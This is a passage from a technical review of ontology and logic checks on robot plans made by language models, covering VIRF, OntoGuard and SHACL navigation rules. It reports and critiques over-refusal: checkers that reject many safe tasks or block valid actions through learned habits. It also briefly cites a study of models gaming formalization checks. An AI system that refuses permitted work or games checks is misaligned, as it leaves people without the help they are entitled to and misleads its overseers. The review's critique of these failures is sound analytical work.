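Two systems that use BFO may apply different axioms. *When one Logic is Not Enough* (2022) points out that the OWL version of BFO 2.0 leaves out axioms that OWL can't express. Restoring them in a more expressive logic can reveal inconsistencies in existing ontologies that OWL reasoners had missed. *DOLCE* (2023) suggests using a foundational ontology to uncover unwanted inferences, even where there is no contradiction. For example, if someone classifies recipes as physical objects, the reasoner may conclude that every recipe has a location in the kitchen, and a person reading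 that conclusion would spot the mistake.

There is little evidence on whether the choice of foundational ontology matters for robots in practice. Wu and colleagues preferred BFO partly because it separates objects from processes and describes physical reality instead of how people talk about it. The first reason doesn't favour BFO over the lightweight version of DOLCE, since both separate objects from events, according to *gUFO* (2026), a comparison that accompanies a rival foundational ontology. The second reason is also weak, because the lightweight DOLCE can represent an object's qualities, and a rule that a conductive pot mustn't go in the microwave would therefore work there too. *gUFO* also criticises BFO for its heavy jargon and lack of support for types of things, though gUFO's developers have an interest in the comparison.

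Wu and colleagues didn't test VIRF with another foundational ontology, and no published robot experiment seems to have swapped BFO for DOLCE and counted the change in violations. It wouldn't be difficult to run the same kitchen rules and scene descriptions under both and inspect every output on which the verdicts differ. Until someone does, a team would probably gain more from testing its rules about mugs and knives than from debating which foundational ontology to use.

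## Turning the model's output into statements that can be checked

A reasoner works only on statements in the terms of its rule base, such as "bowl_1 is made of steel". It can't process a sentence, a photograph or a list of joint angles, so another program has to translate the model's output first. If the translation is wrong, the verdict can be wrong even if the rule is sound and the reasoner is reliable.

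Suppose someone asks the robot to heat soup that is already in the microwave in a steel bowl. One rule in the rule base is that metal in a running microwave is dangerous. To apply that rule, the robot's software has to turn the camera image into statements in four steps, each of which can go wrong.

| Step | Correct result | Possible error | Effect on the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the objects | There is a microwave_1 and a bowl_1 | The software overlooks the bowl behind the dark door | No rule about the bowl applies |
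| Match names to classes | bowl_1 is a Bowl | The software calls it a "dish", which matches no class | An exact lookup rejects the description |
| Assign properties | bowl_1 is made of steel | The software reports ceramic | The rule about metal doesn't apply |
| State relations | microwave_1 contains bowl_1 | The software puts the bowl on top of the microwave | The rule about contents doesn't apply |

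Three of these errors lead to a false pass, in which the check accepts a violation. A rule that describes a danger applies only when every part of the description matches, so one wrong fact is enough to stop the rule from applying.

Unmatched names are the easiest of these errors to notice, and they are common, as the pail and bucket in HEAL showed. Wu and colleagues found them in the benchmark they used to test VIRF, where some tasks asked for a mug in a kitchen that had only a cup. They corrected or removed those tasks, but a robot in someone's home can't do that.

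When a program encounters an unknown name, it can choose the class with the closest meaning instead of rejecting the name. It usually converts each word into a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses get similar numbers, and accepts the nearest class if it is close enough. A loose threshold will match "dish" to Bowl but may also match it to Plate. "Glass" is harder because it can mean a drinking vessel or a material. A wrong match can do more harm than no match because the description then passes the lookup without a warning.

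### From sentences to logic

Magaña Vsevolodovna and Monti (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Models through Neuro-Symbolic Integration and Ontological Reasoning*, built a small system that covers the whole path from a sentence to a verdict. Its rule base is about engines. Oil engines and electric engines are disjoint classes, and a relation called "CausesFailure" connects parts such as pistons and batteries to engines. The system works like this:

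1. A script lists every statement that the vocabulary allows, whether true or false, along with its negation. One example is "battery 1 causes failure of oil engine 1".
2. Templates turn each statement into several English sentences.
3. The researchers train a classifier on these pairs. It is a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that uses the words and short phrases in a new sentence to pick the most probable statement.
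4. When a language model answers a question, the classifier picks the matching statement and the system adds it temporarily to the ontology.
5. An OWL reasoner looks for a contradiction. If it finds one, the system sends the language model an explanation and asks for a new answer.

The researchers report results for four sentences. The system accepted the two true ones and flagged the two false ones, such as "Battery causes failure of oil engine". This shows that the parts work together, but four sentences are too few to support an accuracy figure, and the paper doesn't give one. The researchers also simulated the language model's corrected answers by hand, so the test doesn't show whether a model would use the feedback well.

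The axioms quoted in the paper wouldn't produce those two contradictions by themselves. Even if every battery causes failure in some electric engine, a battery may also cause failure in an oil engine. Deriving the contradictions in OWL requires a stronger axiom, for instance that batteries cause failure only in electric engines. The prototype may well contain one, but such an axiom is easy to forget, and without it the false sentence would pass.

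A bigger problem is that the classifier can only choose from its list. It would turn a sentence about a fuel pump, which this vocabulary lacks, into a statement about some other part unless the designer added an option for "none of these". The list also grows quickly. A kitchen with 50 objects and 10 relations has 50 × 49 × 10 = 24,500 possible statements about pairs of objects, and twice as many with negations.

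Language models can translate a much wider range of sentences. Researchers have mostly measured this on instructions for robots, which they translate into temporal logic, a formal language for rules about order and time. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, give the example "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2". In temporal logic this becomes

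◇ street_5 ∧ □ ¬ parking_lot_2

where ◇ means "eventually", ∧ "and", □ "always" and ¬ "not". The researchers counted a translation as correct if exactly the same sequences of events satisfy it and the reference formula. They used 678 instructions about visiting places and handling objects, 1,992 sentences whose logical structure was absent from the training data, and 599 commands for a rover that inspects a mine. The table gives the percentage that each translator got right.

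| Translator | Places and objects | New structures | Mine rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 74.0 | 97.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra (low setting) | 88.5 | 73.3 | 96.2 |
| Schön and colleagues' own translator | 80.0 | 66.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained for the task | 80.1 | 52.2 | 83.6 |

The two large models ran once each, without training for the task. Even the best result has the wrong formula for about one rover command in 36, and these commands came from a fixed set of patterns and were reworded by a language model. Schön and colleagues note that instructions written by people are scarce, so the error rate for ordinary household speech is unknown.

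Their own translator restricts how formulas are written. For the rover, a small model answers a fixed set of multiple-choice questions, such as whether the command forbids a place and which place it is, and a program assembles the formula from the answers. This takes about a second on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. The result is always a valid formula, but it was the wrong one for 4.6% of the rover commands and 20% of the instructions about places and objects.

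A syntactically valid formula can still be wrong in ways that are hard to spot. For example, the instruction "wash the knife, then cut the tomato" could be translated as ◇(wash ∧ ◇ cut), which requires the robot to wash the knife at some point and cut the tomato after that. A robot that cuts, washes and cuts again satisfies it. If the person wants to keep a dirty knife off the tomato, the formula also has to include ¬cut U wash, which means "no cutting until the knife is washed". Both versions pass a syntax check, so the check can't determine which one the person meant.

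### Names are often harder than structure

*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) measures the logical structure of translations separately from the names they use. In one of its sentences, a warehouse robot has to drop off a "long chair", which the robot's vocabulary calls a bench. When the researchers replaced such phrases with placeholders, the best existing translator got the structure right every time. When it had to work from the original sentences and use the robot's names, only 46.2% of its warehouse formulas were correct. Even with the whole vocabulary in its prompt, GPT-4.1 mini matched only 34.4% of the warehouse phrases to the right names.

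In *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025), the same group had a small classifier choose the matches instead of having a model write them. The classifier first picks an action from the robot's list, then picks objects only of the types that action accepts, so it can't produce "deliver the loading dock to the bench". GinSign got 95.0% of warehouse formulas correct, compared with 38.8% for an earlier method that also got every structure right. However, the classifier had trained on sentences from the same templates, and a family's own words for kitchen items would probably be harder to match.

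Some published scores are too low because the answer key is wrong. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) audited two collections of sentences paired with formulas in first-order logic, a general language with variables and terms such as "every" and "some". They found errors in 42.5% of the 275 reference formulas they checked in one collection and 42% of the 100 in the other. Most of the wrong formulas were syntactically valid. After the corrections, the measured accuracy of Gemma 4 31B rose from 50.9% to 74.2% on the first collection and from 66.0% to 86.0% on the second. The higher scores are consistent with *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025), which reports that even fairly small chat models translate single sentences well.

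Many sentences don't have one right translation. Brunello and colleagues judged 17.8% of the sentences in the first collection and 51% in the second to be ambiguous. In 9.1% and 7% of cases, respectively, the two reviewers, both trained in logic, initially disagreed about whether the reference translation was correct. Context resolves some of the ambiguity, and a translator needs at least a description of what each symbol stands for. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) gives the example of a rule about calibrating a sensor after detecting an obstacle, whose formula depends on which symbol means "calibrate".

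A designer can avoid part of this work by having the language model write its plans in the robot's vocabulary, as the prompts in HEAL did. But the model then has to do the translation itself, and it may still write "bowl_1 is made of ceramic" in valid OWL when the bowl is steel.

### From images to a scene description

To build a scene description from an image, Wu and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 in three stages:

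1. The model receives the whole image and lists the objects in it, each with a category and a box around its position.
2. For each object, the model receives the part of the image inside the box and reports the object's state and material. It may answer "unknown" for the material.
3. The model receives the images again with a list of the object labels, and states relations such as "Apple isOn CounterTop".

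A program then converts the answers into OWL statements. For comparison, the researchers replaced only the first stage with a specialised object detector. They ran both versions on 30 simulated kitchen scenes and compared the labels with the simulator's list of objects.

| | Three-stage model | Detector first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of object labels | 76.3% | 35.8% |
| Objects listed per scene | 174 | 109 |
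| Classes listed per scene | 55 | 36 |
| Time per scene | 168 seconds | 85 seconds |

The accuracy figure is an F1 score, which combines the share of reported labels that are correct with the share of real ones that the software found. Wu and colleagues didn't score the materials or relations, and the microwave rule depends on both. The time is also a problem, since somebody could easily put a steel bowl in the microwave during the nearly three minutes the software needs per scene.

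The printed prompts could let errors through in several ways. The first requires a confidence of 1.0 for every object, so later programs can't distinguish a clear sighting from a guess. The second includes the label from the first stage. If the model has labelled a steel jug as a vase, the second prompt refers to "a vase", and the model may well give the material as ceramic. The third uses plain labels such as "Cup" in its example. In a kitchen with two glasses, the software would need to number them so that the reasoner could determine which one is on the shelf.

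Wu and colleagues prefer a system that lists too many objects to one that lists too few. They argue that later checks can correct an imaginary object, whereas missing a bottle of chemicals could be catastrophic. Their preference makes sense for hazards, but listing an imaginary cup would make the existence check pass when it should fail, so which error is safer depends on the rule.

For VIRF's main tests, the researchers ran the three stages on each of three to five views of a scene and merged the results with a script. A person then corrected the remaining perception errors, so the safety results in the next section assume a correct scene description.

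### A consistent description can be false

If a reasoner finds no contradiction, the description fits some possible kitchen, but it may not fit the real one. For example, the scene description might list the steel bowl as ceramic and include nothing else about its material. The reasoner correctly finds no contradiction, because a bowl can be ceramic. The rule about metal then doesn't apply, so the robot starts the microwave.

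Wu and colleagues tested what happens when perception fails, and VIRF responded safely in every trial. They altered the scene description in three tasks:

- In a heating task, they described a plate as both plastic and metallic.
- In a cleaning task, they set the chemical composition of a spray bottle to "unknown".
- In a task to slice a tomato, they removed the knife.

VIRF asked the user a question or declined the task each time. These results support a narrower conclusion than the researchers' claim that the logic is a robust safety net for perception failures, because all three errors left something in the description for a program to detect: a conflict, the word "unknown", or the absence of an object that the plan needed. If the description had listed a metal plate only as plastic, there would have been no conflict. If it had listed bleach as water, there would have been no unknown value.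 If the missing object had been a bottle of ammonia next to the bleach, the plan would have looked complete. The test didn't include such errors, which are probably common, since a vision model that misjudges a material will normally report one wrong material, not two incompatible ones.

The errors also add up. To apply the microwave rule, the software needs at least three facts: that there is a bowl, that it is steel, and that it is inside the microwave. Suppose each fact is right 76.3% of the time and the errors are independent. The chance that all three are right is

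0.763³ ≈ 0.44

and for five facts it is 0.763⁵ ≈ 0.26. These sums borrow the F1 score for labels as if it were the probability that any fact is correct, so they only illustrate the scale of the problem. To get all five facts right 95% of the time, the software would have to get each one right about 99% of the time.

The errors are unlikely to be independent. Glare on the microwave door can cause errors in the label, the material and the relation at once, and a wrong label in the first stage can lead to a wrong material in the second. The chance that all three facts are right could range from 29%, if no two errors occur together, to 76%, if the errors overlap as much as possible.

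When errors fall in the same scenes, more scenes are entirely correct, but the bad ones are harder to detect because their wrong facts tend to agree with each other. For example, if the software mistakes a steel jug for a ceramic vase, it records a label, a material and perhaps a fragile surface that are consistent with each other, so the reasoner finds no contradiction.

### Motor commands and predicted video

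A checker can use the geometry of the robot's arm to calculate where a motor command will move the gripper. It can then look up which object is there and write a statement such as "the robot is reaching for glass_1". Each type of robot needs its own calculation because every command is tied to a particular body, as Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues note in *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models* (2026).

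If the arm's path ends at an empty spot on the shelf, the policy may be reaching for a cup that isn't there or just moving the arm out of the way. The command doesn't include a goal, so the checker has to infer one from whether the gripper opens and closes, or from the instruction the robot was following.

Video, by contrast, shows how a scene changes but not which actions a robot would need to produce the change, as Karcini and colleagues point out. Some newer robot models predict video frames and movements together, so a checker could test the video before the robot moves. This helps only if the movements would lead to what the video shows.

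To check a predicted video against an ontology, a program first has to turn it into statements about lasting objects. An object detector outlines everything it recognises in each frame. A tracker then links the outlines from one frame to the next by their position, movement and appearance, so that the glass in frame 1 and the glass in frame 40 are both glass_1. The program can now apply three of the rules that a generated video is likely to break:

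- **Persistence.** The track of glass_1 may end only if the glass leaves the picture or something covers it.
- **Number.** If two glasses were on the shelf and nobody has added or removed one, there should still be two. A new track that begins in the middle of an open shelf is a violation.
- **Solidity.** Two solid objects can't occupy the same space. Overlapping outlines aren't enough to show this, because one object may be in front of the other, so the program also has to estimate depth.

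The tracker's errors can look like violations or hide them. When the robot's arm blocks the view of a glass, the tracker keeps the glass's label for a set number of frames. In a video with 24 frames a second, a tracker that waits for 30 frames will not flag a glass that vanishes for a second, while one that waits for only 5 may raise a false alarm each time the arm passes. Some trackers fill these gaps with an estimate of the object's position, which would hide the error that the check is meant to find. The tracker may also swap the labels of two identical glasses that pass close to each other.

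One way to separate the two sources of error is to run the checker on real footage first. Real glasses don't vanish, so any persistence alarm on that footage must come from the detector or the tracker. The limit from the steel bowl would remain even with a perfect tracker, because a video in which the glass stays on the shelf passes all three rules even if the real arm would knock it to the floor.

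### Getting a second opinion

A reasoner can detect a false statement only if another statement conflicts with it. Designers can obtain more statements to compare by adding a sensor, taking more views, using another model or asking a person. Each of these helps less if it tends to be wrong in the same situations as the original source.

A second sensor helps most when it measures something different from the first. For example, a camera could easily mistake a white-enamelled steel bowl for ceramic, but a metal sensor in the gripper would detect the steel. The scene description would then contain both "ceramic" and "metal", and a disjointness axiom would turn the camera's mistake into a contradiction. A second camera in the same position would add almost nothing. Even an ordinary camera and a depth camera can both fail on clear glass.

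Extra views take less effort, since the robot only has to move its camera. If the model judges a yes-or-no fact correctly 76.3% of the time from each of three views, and the errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 86% of the time. If the errors are the same in all three views, the vote is no more accurate than a single view. Moving the camera helps with glare and hidden objects, but not with the enamelled bowl, which looks ceramic from every side.

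A model is a weak check on its own output because, as Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026) argue in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, it inherits the biases that caused the error. Their system checks reports on damaged medical devices by comparing structured facts, such as dates and serial numbers, exactly with the source and using a similarity score for free text. It detected over 83% of the invented structured facts and 72% of the inventions in free text. A robot's software could likewise compare object names exactly and use the less reliable similarity score only for descriptions that have no fixed form.

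A different model should do better than the same one, but it has probably learned from similar images and text, and it can miss small errors. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 judged whether translations into logic had invented, changed or left out anything. The researchers checked 50 cases by hand and found six in which the judge had missed an error, such as one predicate in place of another. In a kitchen, a translation could say "on" instead of "inside". VIRF runs a greater risk of shared errors because its tests used Gemini 2.5 both to describe scenes and to plan.

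Models seem more useful for choosing what a person should check. Brunello and colleagues had Gemma 4 review the reference formulas, and in the first collection it wrongly flagged about 3% of the correct ones. By starting with the flagged formulas, people could bring that collection to 90% accuracy after reviewing about 20% of it. Without the flags, they would have had to review more than 76%.

The robot can also ask its user, who may know what the bowl is made of. VIRF does this when the description contains a contradiction or an unknown value. But a confident false statement triggers no question, and VIRF's first prompt makes the model state every sighting confidently. It would be safer to let the rule trigger the question. For example, before starting a microwave, the robot could ask the user to confirm the material of anything inside, whatever the camera reported. People who get too many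 questions will start to agree without looking, so the robot should ask only about facts on which a hard constraint depends. The user should also check the object itself, for example by holding a fridge magnet to the enamelled bowl to detect the steel, because someone who looks at the robot's photograph on a phone may make the same mistake as the camera.

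## Checking a scene description or plan before the robot moves

If a scene description uses the same terms as the rule base, a program can test a plan before the robot moves. The program copies the description, updates the copy to show how each action would change the kitchen, and checks for violations after every update. This method suits plans made of named actions, such as "open the microwave", because a developer can specify in advance what each action requires and changes.

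The full procedure has seven steps:

1. Check the scene description as it stands, for contradictions and for dangers that already exist.
2. Make a copy of it.
3. Take the next action in the plan and test its preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before the action can start. For example, the robot can't put a pot into a microwave with a closed door.
4. Apply the action's effects to the copy. Putting the pot in adds "the microwave contains the pot" and deletes "the robot is holding the pot".
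5. Run the reasoner on the changed copy and look for violations.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the plan ends or fails, then return a verdict of safe, unsafe or unknown.
7. If the plan is unsafe, send the reason to the planner and ask for a new plan. If the verdict is unknown, get the missing fact from a sensor or a person. Let the robot move only if the plan is safe.

An ordinary program has to make the deletions in step 4, because an OWL reasoner only adds conclusions. The program should also discard the reasoner's conclusions before each new action. Otherwise "the microwave is dangerous" could stay in the copy after the plan has switched the microwave off.

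VIRF, Wu and colleagues' household safety checker, follows most of this procedure. As published, it skips step 1 and first runs the reasoner after the first action, which causes problems when the scene is already dangerous. For example, one of its rules classifies ammonia near bleach as a toxic gas hazard. If the two bottles are already side by side, a plan that begins by finding the bleach fails the check after its first action, even if the plan is to move the bleach to another cupboard. A robot that checks the starting scene can avoid this by blocking only plans that create a danger or make an existing one worse.

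Reasoning takes far longer than simulating the actions, so VIRF first works out the state of the kitchen after every action, then checks all the states in parallel. Checking a seven-step plan one step at a time would take 7 to 14 seconds, while Wu and colleagues report that the parallel version takes about three seconds.

### A metal pot in the microwave

Wu and colleagues work through an example in which a language model plans to heat a pot. The scene description lists a microwave with its door closed, a pot, a knife and a countertop. VIRF defines each danger as a class. Slightly simplified, the relevant definition is:

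```
UnsafeMicrowaveUsage EquivalentTo:
    Microwave
    and (hasState some OnState)
    and (contains some (PhysicalObject and (hasMaterial value Metal)))
```

A microwave belongs to this class if it is on and contains at least one metal object. The table shows how the plan proceeds in the simulation.

| Step | Action | Is the microwave on? | Is there metal inside? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
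| 1–4 | Find the microwave, pick up the pot, find the microwave again, open it | No | No | No danger found |
| 5 | Put the pot in | No | Yes | No danger found |
| 6 | Close the door | No | Yes | No danger found |
| 7 | Turn the microwave on | Yes | Yes | Unsafe |

The scene description doesn't give the pot's material. The reasoner infers it from the axiom that every pot is metal.

The conclusion also depends on an axiom linking two relations. After step 5, the simulation records the microwave as the pot's location using "hasLocation", while the rule uses "contains". Wu and colleagues treat the two as equivalent when they explain the result, but a reasoner can do that only if the axiom is present. Without it, step 7 would still pass even though the simulation places the pot in the microwave.

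When a plan fails, VIRF assembles a report with the number of the failed step, the rule it broke, the smallest set of facts that triggered the rule, the objects involved and a suggested correction. A template turns the report into English, because the researchers found that language models don't reliably interpret raw structured data. The message ends with an instruction for the model to write a new plan or abort the task.

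In a similar example about heating soup, the model responds with a new plan that moves the soup from the metal pot to a glass bowl: pick up the pot, pour the soup into the bowl, put the bowl in the microwave and switch on the microwave. Wu and colleagues mark this plan as verified safe, but it omits putting down the pot, picking up the bowl and opening the microwave door. They may have shortened the plan for the figure. If they didn't, the precondition check should have rejected it for the missing steps, which a rule about metal can't detect.

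### When the reasoner finds no danger

Let K be the rule base together with the changed copy of the scene description, and let D be the statement that the microwave is dangerous. If K contains no contradiction, there are three possibilities:

- D follows from K, so the plan is unsafe.
- "Not D" follows from K, so the plan is safe as far as this rule is concerned.
- Neither follows from K, so the verdict is unknown.

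VIRF's published checking procedure tests only whether it can derive a danger. If it reaches the end of the plan without deriving one, it returns "safe", so it doesn't distinguish plans shown to be safe from plans whose safety is unknown. The surrounding loop has a branch that asks the user when the verdict is unknown, but the checking procedure never returns that verdict.

VIRF's reasoner leaves open whether there is an unreported danger, but the program that reads its output accepts the plan if no danger has been proved. This amounts to making the closed-world assumption one step later, which weakens Wu and colleagues' case for open-world reasoning.

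The exception is the rule about materials marked "unknown" in a running microwave. The reasoner treats "UnknownMaterial" as a named class that the vision software has to assert, like steel or glass, and the rule classifies the situation as dangerous rather than unknown. The table uses the example of a bowl in a running microwave to compare VIRF's printed procedure with one that tries to prove both danger and safety.

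| What the scene description contains | VIRF's printed procedure | Procedure that tests both |
|---|---|---|
| The bowl is steel | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| The bowl is glass, and nothing else is inside | Safe | Safe |
| The bowl's material is "unknown" | Unsafe | Unknown |
| The bowl's material is missing | Safe | Unknown |

The last two rows describe the same gap in the robot's knowledge, but VIRF's procedure, as printed, gives them opposite verdicts. The working system must have some way to return an "unknown" verdict, since it asked the user about the spray bottle whose contents the researchers had marked "unknown".

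Testing for both requires more evidence. To prove that the microwave is safe, the reasoner needs the material of everything inside, an axiom that glass isn't metal, and a statement that the list of contents is complete. Without that statement, an open-world reasoner can't rule out a spoon behind the bowl. OWL can express "this microwave contains only bowl_1", but the robot should assert it only after inspecting the inside. A robot that required this much evidence for every rule would rarely be able to start cooking, so it makes sense to reserve the stricter test for rules whose violation could do serious harm.

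Proving that a plan follows one rule doesn't help when another rule is missing, such as a rule against putting a cat in the microwave. A list of what may go in the microwave, such as food and suitable containers, would protect the cat even if nobody had thought of cats. It would also block harmless things missing from the list.

### VIRF's main experiment

Wu and colleagues tested VIRF on 210 tasks in 28 simulated kitchens. They took the tasks from SafeAgentBench, a test of whether household agents avoid hazards, and corrected many of them. For instance, they relabelled requests to microwave a whole potato as unsafe because steam can make it burst. Gemini 2.5 wrote the plans, and VIRF worked from the hand-corrected scene descriptions.

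The table gives percentages for the main versions.

| Version | Plans with a hazardous action | Tasks completed | Unsafe tasks not rejected | Safe tasks rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 11.9 | 56.8 | 32.7 | 16.5 |
| Planner with a second language model as critic | 7.6 | 57.3 | 28.6 | 18.9 |
| Planner with the rules in its prompt | 0.9 | 70.5 | 13.3 | 21.4 |
| VIRF with drafted rules only | 11.0 | 57.8 | 31.9 | 15.5 |
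| VIRF with hand-written rules only | 1.0 | 70.4 | 19.5 | 23.7 |
| VIRF that rejects without giving reasons | 0.0 | 63.4 | 15.9 | 33.0 |
| Full VIRF | 0.0 | 77.3 | 12.1 | 20.2 |

The comparison between full VIRF and the planner alone changes several things at once, because the planner alone had no access to the safety rules or the corrected scene descriptions. When the researchers put the rules into its prompt, its share of hazardous plans fell from 11.9% to 0.9%. The remaining difference from VIRF is about two plans out of 210. On this evidence, most of the safety gain came from giving the model the rules, although Wu and colleagues conclude that active verification is required.

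The best evidence for VIRF's design comes from a version that rejected plans without giving reasons. It was just as safe, but it completed 63.4% of tasks, compared with 77.3% for full VIRF, and it turned down a third of the safe tasks. A planner that learns only that its plan is invalid often gives up. One explanation is usually enough, since full VIRF averaged 1.1 rounds of feedback on the safe tasks it completed. In another condition, Gemini received a single report on each task it had failed and tried again, and it completed 76.8% of tasks without a hazardous plan. However, the researchers used the outcomes to choose which tasks to retry, including safe tasks the model had wrongly refused, and a robot in a kitchen wouldn't have that information.

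#### What the hand-written rules contribute

As with safety, nearly all the improvement in completed tasks appeared only once the researchers had added the hand-written rules.

Four of these rules, which classify every throwing, dropping, breaking and dirtying action as dangerous, account for much of the safety performance. In their own audit, Wu and colleagues attribute about 45% of the benchmark's hazardous situations to simple, single-step actions, mainly these four. A blanket ban on them will therefore score very well on this benchmark, but it would serve a household badly, because it would also stop the robot from doing harmless things such as dropping a teabag into a mug.

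Several other rules read like descriptions of individual test tasks. One forbids a tomato in a running coffee machine, and another flags any drawer that contains an egg. Wu and colleagues maintain that the hand-written rules are general and not fitted to the benchmark, which is hard to accept for the tomato rule. They also give the number of these rules as 13 in one place and 30 in another, but print 23.

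The rise in completed tasks probably comes from rules about how the simulator works rather than from better reasoning about safety. Three of the hand-written rules are of this kind: the robot must locate an object before handling it, must name a particular appliance instead of using a general "cook" action, and can't slice with the knife already in its hand. A planner that breaks one of these rules fails the task even if nothing dangerous happens. The version with only drafted rules lacked these three rules and completed 57.8% of tasks. The planner with all the rules in its prompt completed 70.5% without any checker.

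#### How 0% fits with 12.1%

Full VIRF produced no hazardous plans, yet it failed to reject 12.1% of the unsafe tasks. This is possible because a robot can accept an unsafe task and carry it out harmlessly. For example, if someone asks it to heat a metal pot of soup in the microwave, it might heat the soup in a glass bowl instead. Whether that is a success depends on the substitution. The person probably wanted hot soup and wouldn't mind the bowl, but they might object if the robot turned on the shower because it couldn't find the washing machine, as one of the models in HEAL did.

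The evaluation seems to have judged hazards by something other than VIRF's own rules. If it had used those rules, none of VIRF's final plans could have counted as hazardous, because VIRF returns only plans that pass them. But when Qwen-72B, a weaker planner, wrote the plans, 1.3% of the final plans contained a hazardous action. The check must have missed those hazards, so the 0% with Gemini depends on both the checker and a planner that rarely proposed hazards outside the rules.

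A low hazard rate can also mean that the robot does nothing. With the much smaller Qwen-7B, VIRF again produced no hazardous plans, but it rejected 97.9% of safe tasks and completed none.

### Rules learned from demonstrations

In *OntoGuard*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) extracted rules from recordings of successful behaviour instead of writing them by hand. Their system checks each action that a language model proposes before the simulator carries it out. Unlike VIRF, it doesn't simulate the rest of the plan, so it can approve an action that leads to a dead end three steps later.

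OntoGuard applies two checks, and an action has to pass both:

- The behavioural check tests whether the agent has already done everything that should come first. In one task about plant genetics, the agent mustn't open the beehive until the plants have flowered.
- The environmental check tests whether the action is physically possible in the current state. An agent can't pick up a seed before the plant has produced one.

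For the behavioural rules, a language model first converts the recordings into standard action names. A program then looks at the five actions before each occurrence of a target action α and scores every candidate prerequisite β:

score(β, α) = number of times β appears in those windows ÷ total number of actions in those windows

If the score exceeds a threshold, the program requires β before α. It exempts actions that mostly occur at the start of tasks, so the agent can still explore.

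For the environmental rules, the program compares the state before and after each action and records any new facts. Since the recordings don't cover every object, a language model fills the gaps with facts from ConceptNet, a public collection of common-sense statements about what things are used for and can do. When an action fails either check, the agent receives a message about the broken rule and tries again. After a set number of failures, the system stops attempting the task.

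#### Habits that become prohibitions

The formula measures how common an action is, not whether it is necessary. If everyone in a set of tea-making recordings took a cup from the shelf before switching on the kettle, the program would learn that taking a cup is a prerequisite for boiling water. It would then wrongly stop a robot that switched on the kettle first. Raising the threshold doesn't solve this, because a habit that everyone shares gets the same score as a real precondition.

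The scoring also favors repeated actions. It counts only the five actions before each target, so an action that occurs exactly once before every target scores 0.2, while an irrelevant action that people repeat, such as looking around twice, scores 0.4. A threshold low enough to keep prerequisites that occur once will therefore also keep irrelevant actions that are repeated. A prerequisite that always comes six actions before the target scores nothing.

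The check can also pass an action it should block. It accepts a prerequisite that appears anywhere in the agent's history, so opening the microwave still counts after the agent has closed it. The environmental check would have to detect that the door is closed.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge a "conservative bias", and their results show it. The circuit in an electrical conductivity task can be wired correctly in many ways, but the recordings contained only some of them. OntoGuard blocked valid wiring and succeeded in 78.0% of runs, while ReAct succeeded in 88.0% without any rules. In a circuit-building task, OntoGuard scored 88.9, and removing all its rules raised the score to 95.2.

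The researchers also tested the checks separately on 200 valid actions from expert recordings and 200 invalid ones from ReAct's failures. Of the actions OntoGuard approved, 98.5% were valid, but it blocked about 15% of the valid actions. Judging by these figures, it approved only two or three of the 200 invalid actions. GPT-4, judging the same actions without any rules, approved about 58 of the invalid ones. OntoGuard probably blocks valid actions more often in practice, because the valid actions in this test came from the same kind of expert recordings as the rules. An agent that solves a task in its own way will depart from those recordings more often.

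Liu and colleagues argue that blocking a valid action only means another attempt at planning, while an invalid action may be irreversible. That is reasonable for a single mistake, but if the rule forbids the only way to reach the goal in a particular kitchen, every attempt will fail and the robot will abandon the task.

#### OntoGuard's overall results

OntoGuard averaged 89.56 points out of 100 across the 30 types of task in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. The next best method, DGAP, which uses a trained model to score possible actions, averaged 85.91, and ReAct averaged 36.43. All three used GPT-4. OntoGuard's score is the best of three runs, so its typical score would be lower.

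For VirtualHome, the household simulator that HEAL also used, they report averages over several runs. The figures below are percentages.

| Setting | OntoGuard: tasks completed | DGAP: tasks completed | OntoGuard: sequences without an execution error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks and rooms | 89.5 | 88.0 | 94.8 |
| New rooms | 64.5 | 62.7 | 74.2 |
| New tasks | 74.5 | 72.2 | 76.2 |

OntoGuard's lead over DGAP is small in every setting, and the reported margins of error overlap. SwiftSage, which combines a fast model with a slower one, ran without errors more often on new tasks, at 78.3%. The last column matters most for a check on hard constraints. In new rooms, about one sequence in four still caused an execution error, even though every action in it had passed both checks.

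Learning the order of actions from expert recordings seems to have mainly helped the agent finish its tasks, and did little to prevent impossible actions. On four ScienceWorld tasks, Liu and colleagues removed all the expert recordings and kept only the rules from ConceptNet. The share of sequences that ran without errors barely changed, from 92.0% to 91.0%, but the share that completed the task fell from 85.8% to 57.3%.

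This suggests treating most learned orderings as advice, which could be included in the planner's prompt and overridden when there is a reason. To find the few that should be hard constraints, a team could try each action in a simulator without its supposed prerequisite and keep the rule only if the action fails. For example, if a kettle boils before anyone fetches a cup, fetching the cup first would not be a hard constraint. A person would still have to decide which rules are needed to prevent dangers that the simulator doesn't model.

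### Rules that only add a cost

De Gasperis, Facchini and Rehman, in *Ontology-Guided Multi-Modal Perception for Trusted and Explainable Robotic Action*, use SHACL to check navigation in less than 10 milliseconds per query. A neural network labels the parts of a camera image, software turns the labels into a graph, and a validator tests the graph against 14 shapes. One shape forbids the robot from being inside a restricted zone, and another limits its speed in a caution zone to 0.5 metres per second. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm rather than a generative model, then plans the path. The researchers tested the system on about 25,000 recorded images, not on a moving robot.

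In the reported results, over 95% of checks conformed to the rules. That would be good for a preference, but it isn't enough for a hard constraint, because the robot would carry on in the remaining cases. The shapes add a penalty to routes that pass near or through a restricted zone, but they don't block them. A* will still choose such a route if the alternative adds more than the penalty. For example, a penalty equivalent to five metres won't prevent a shortcut that saves ten metres.

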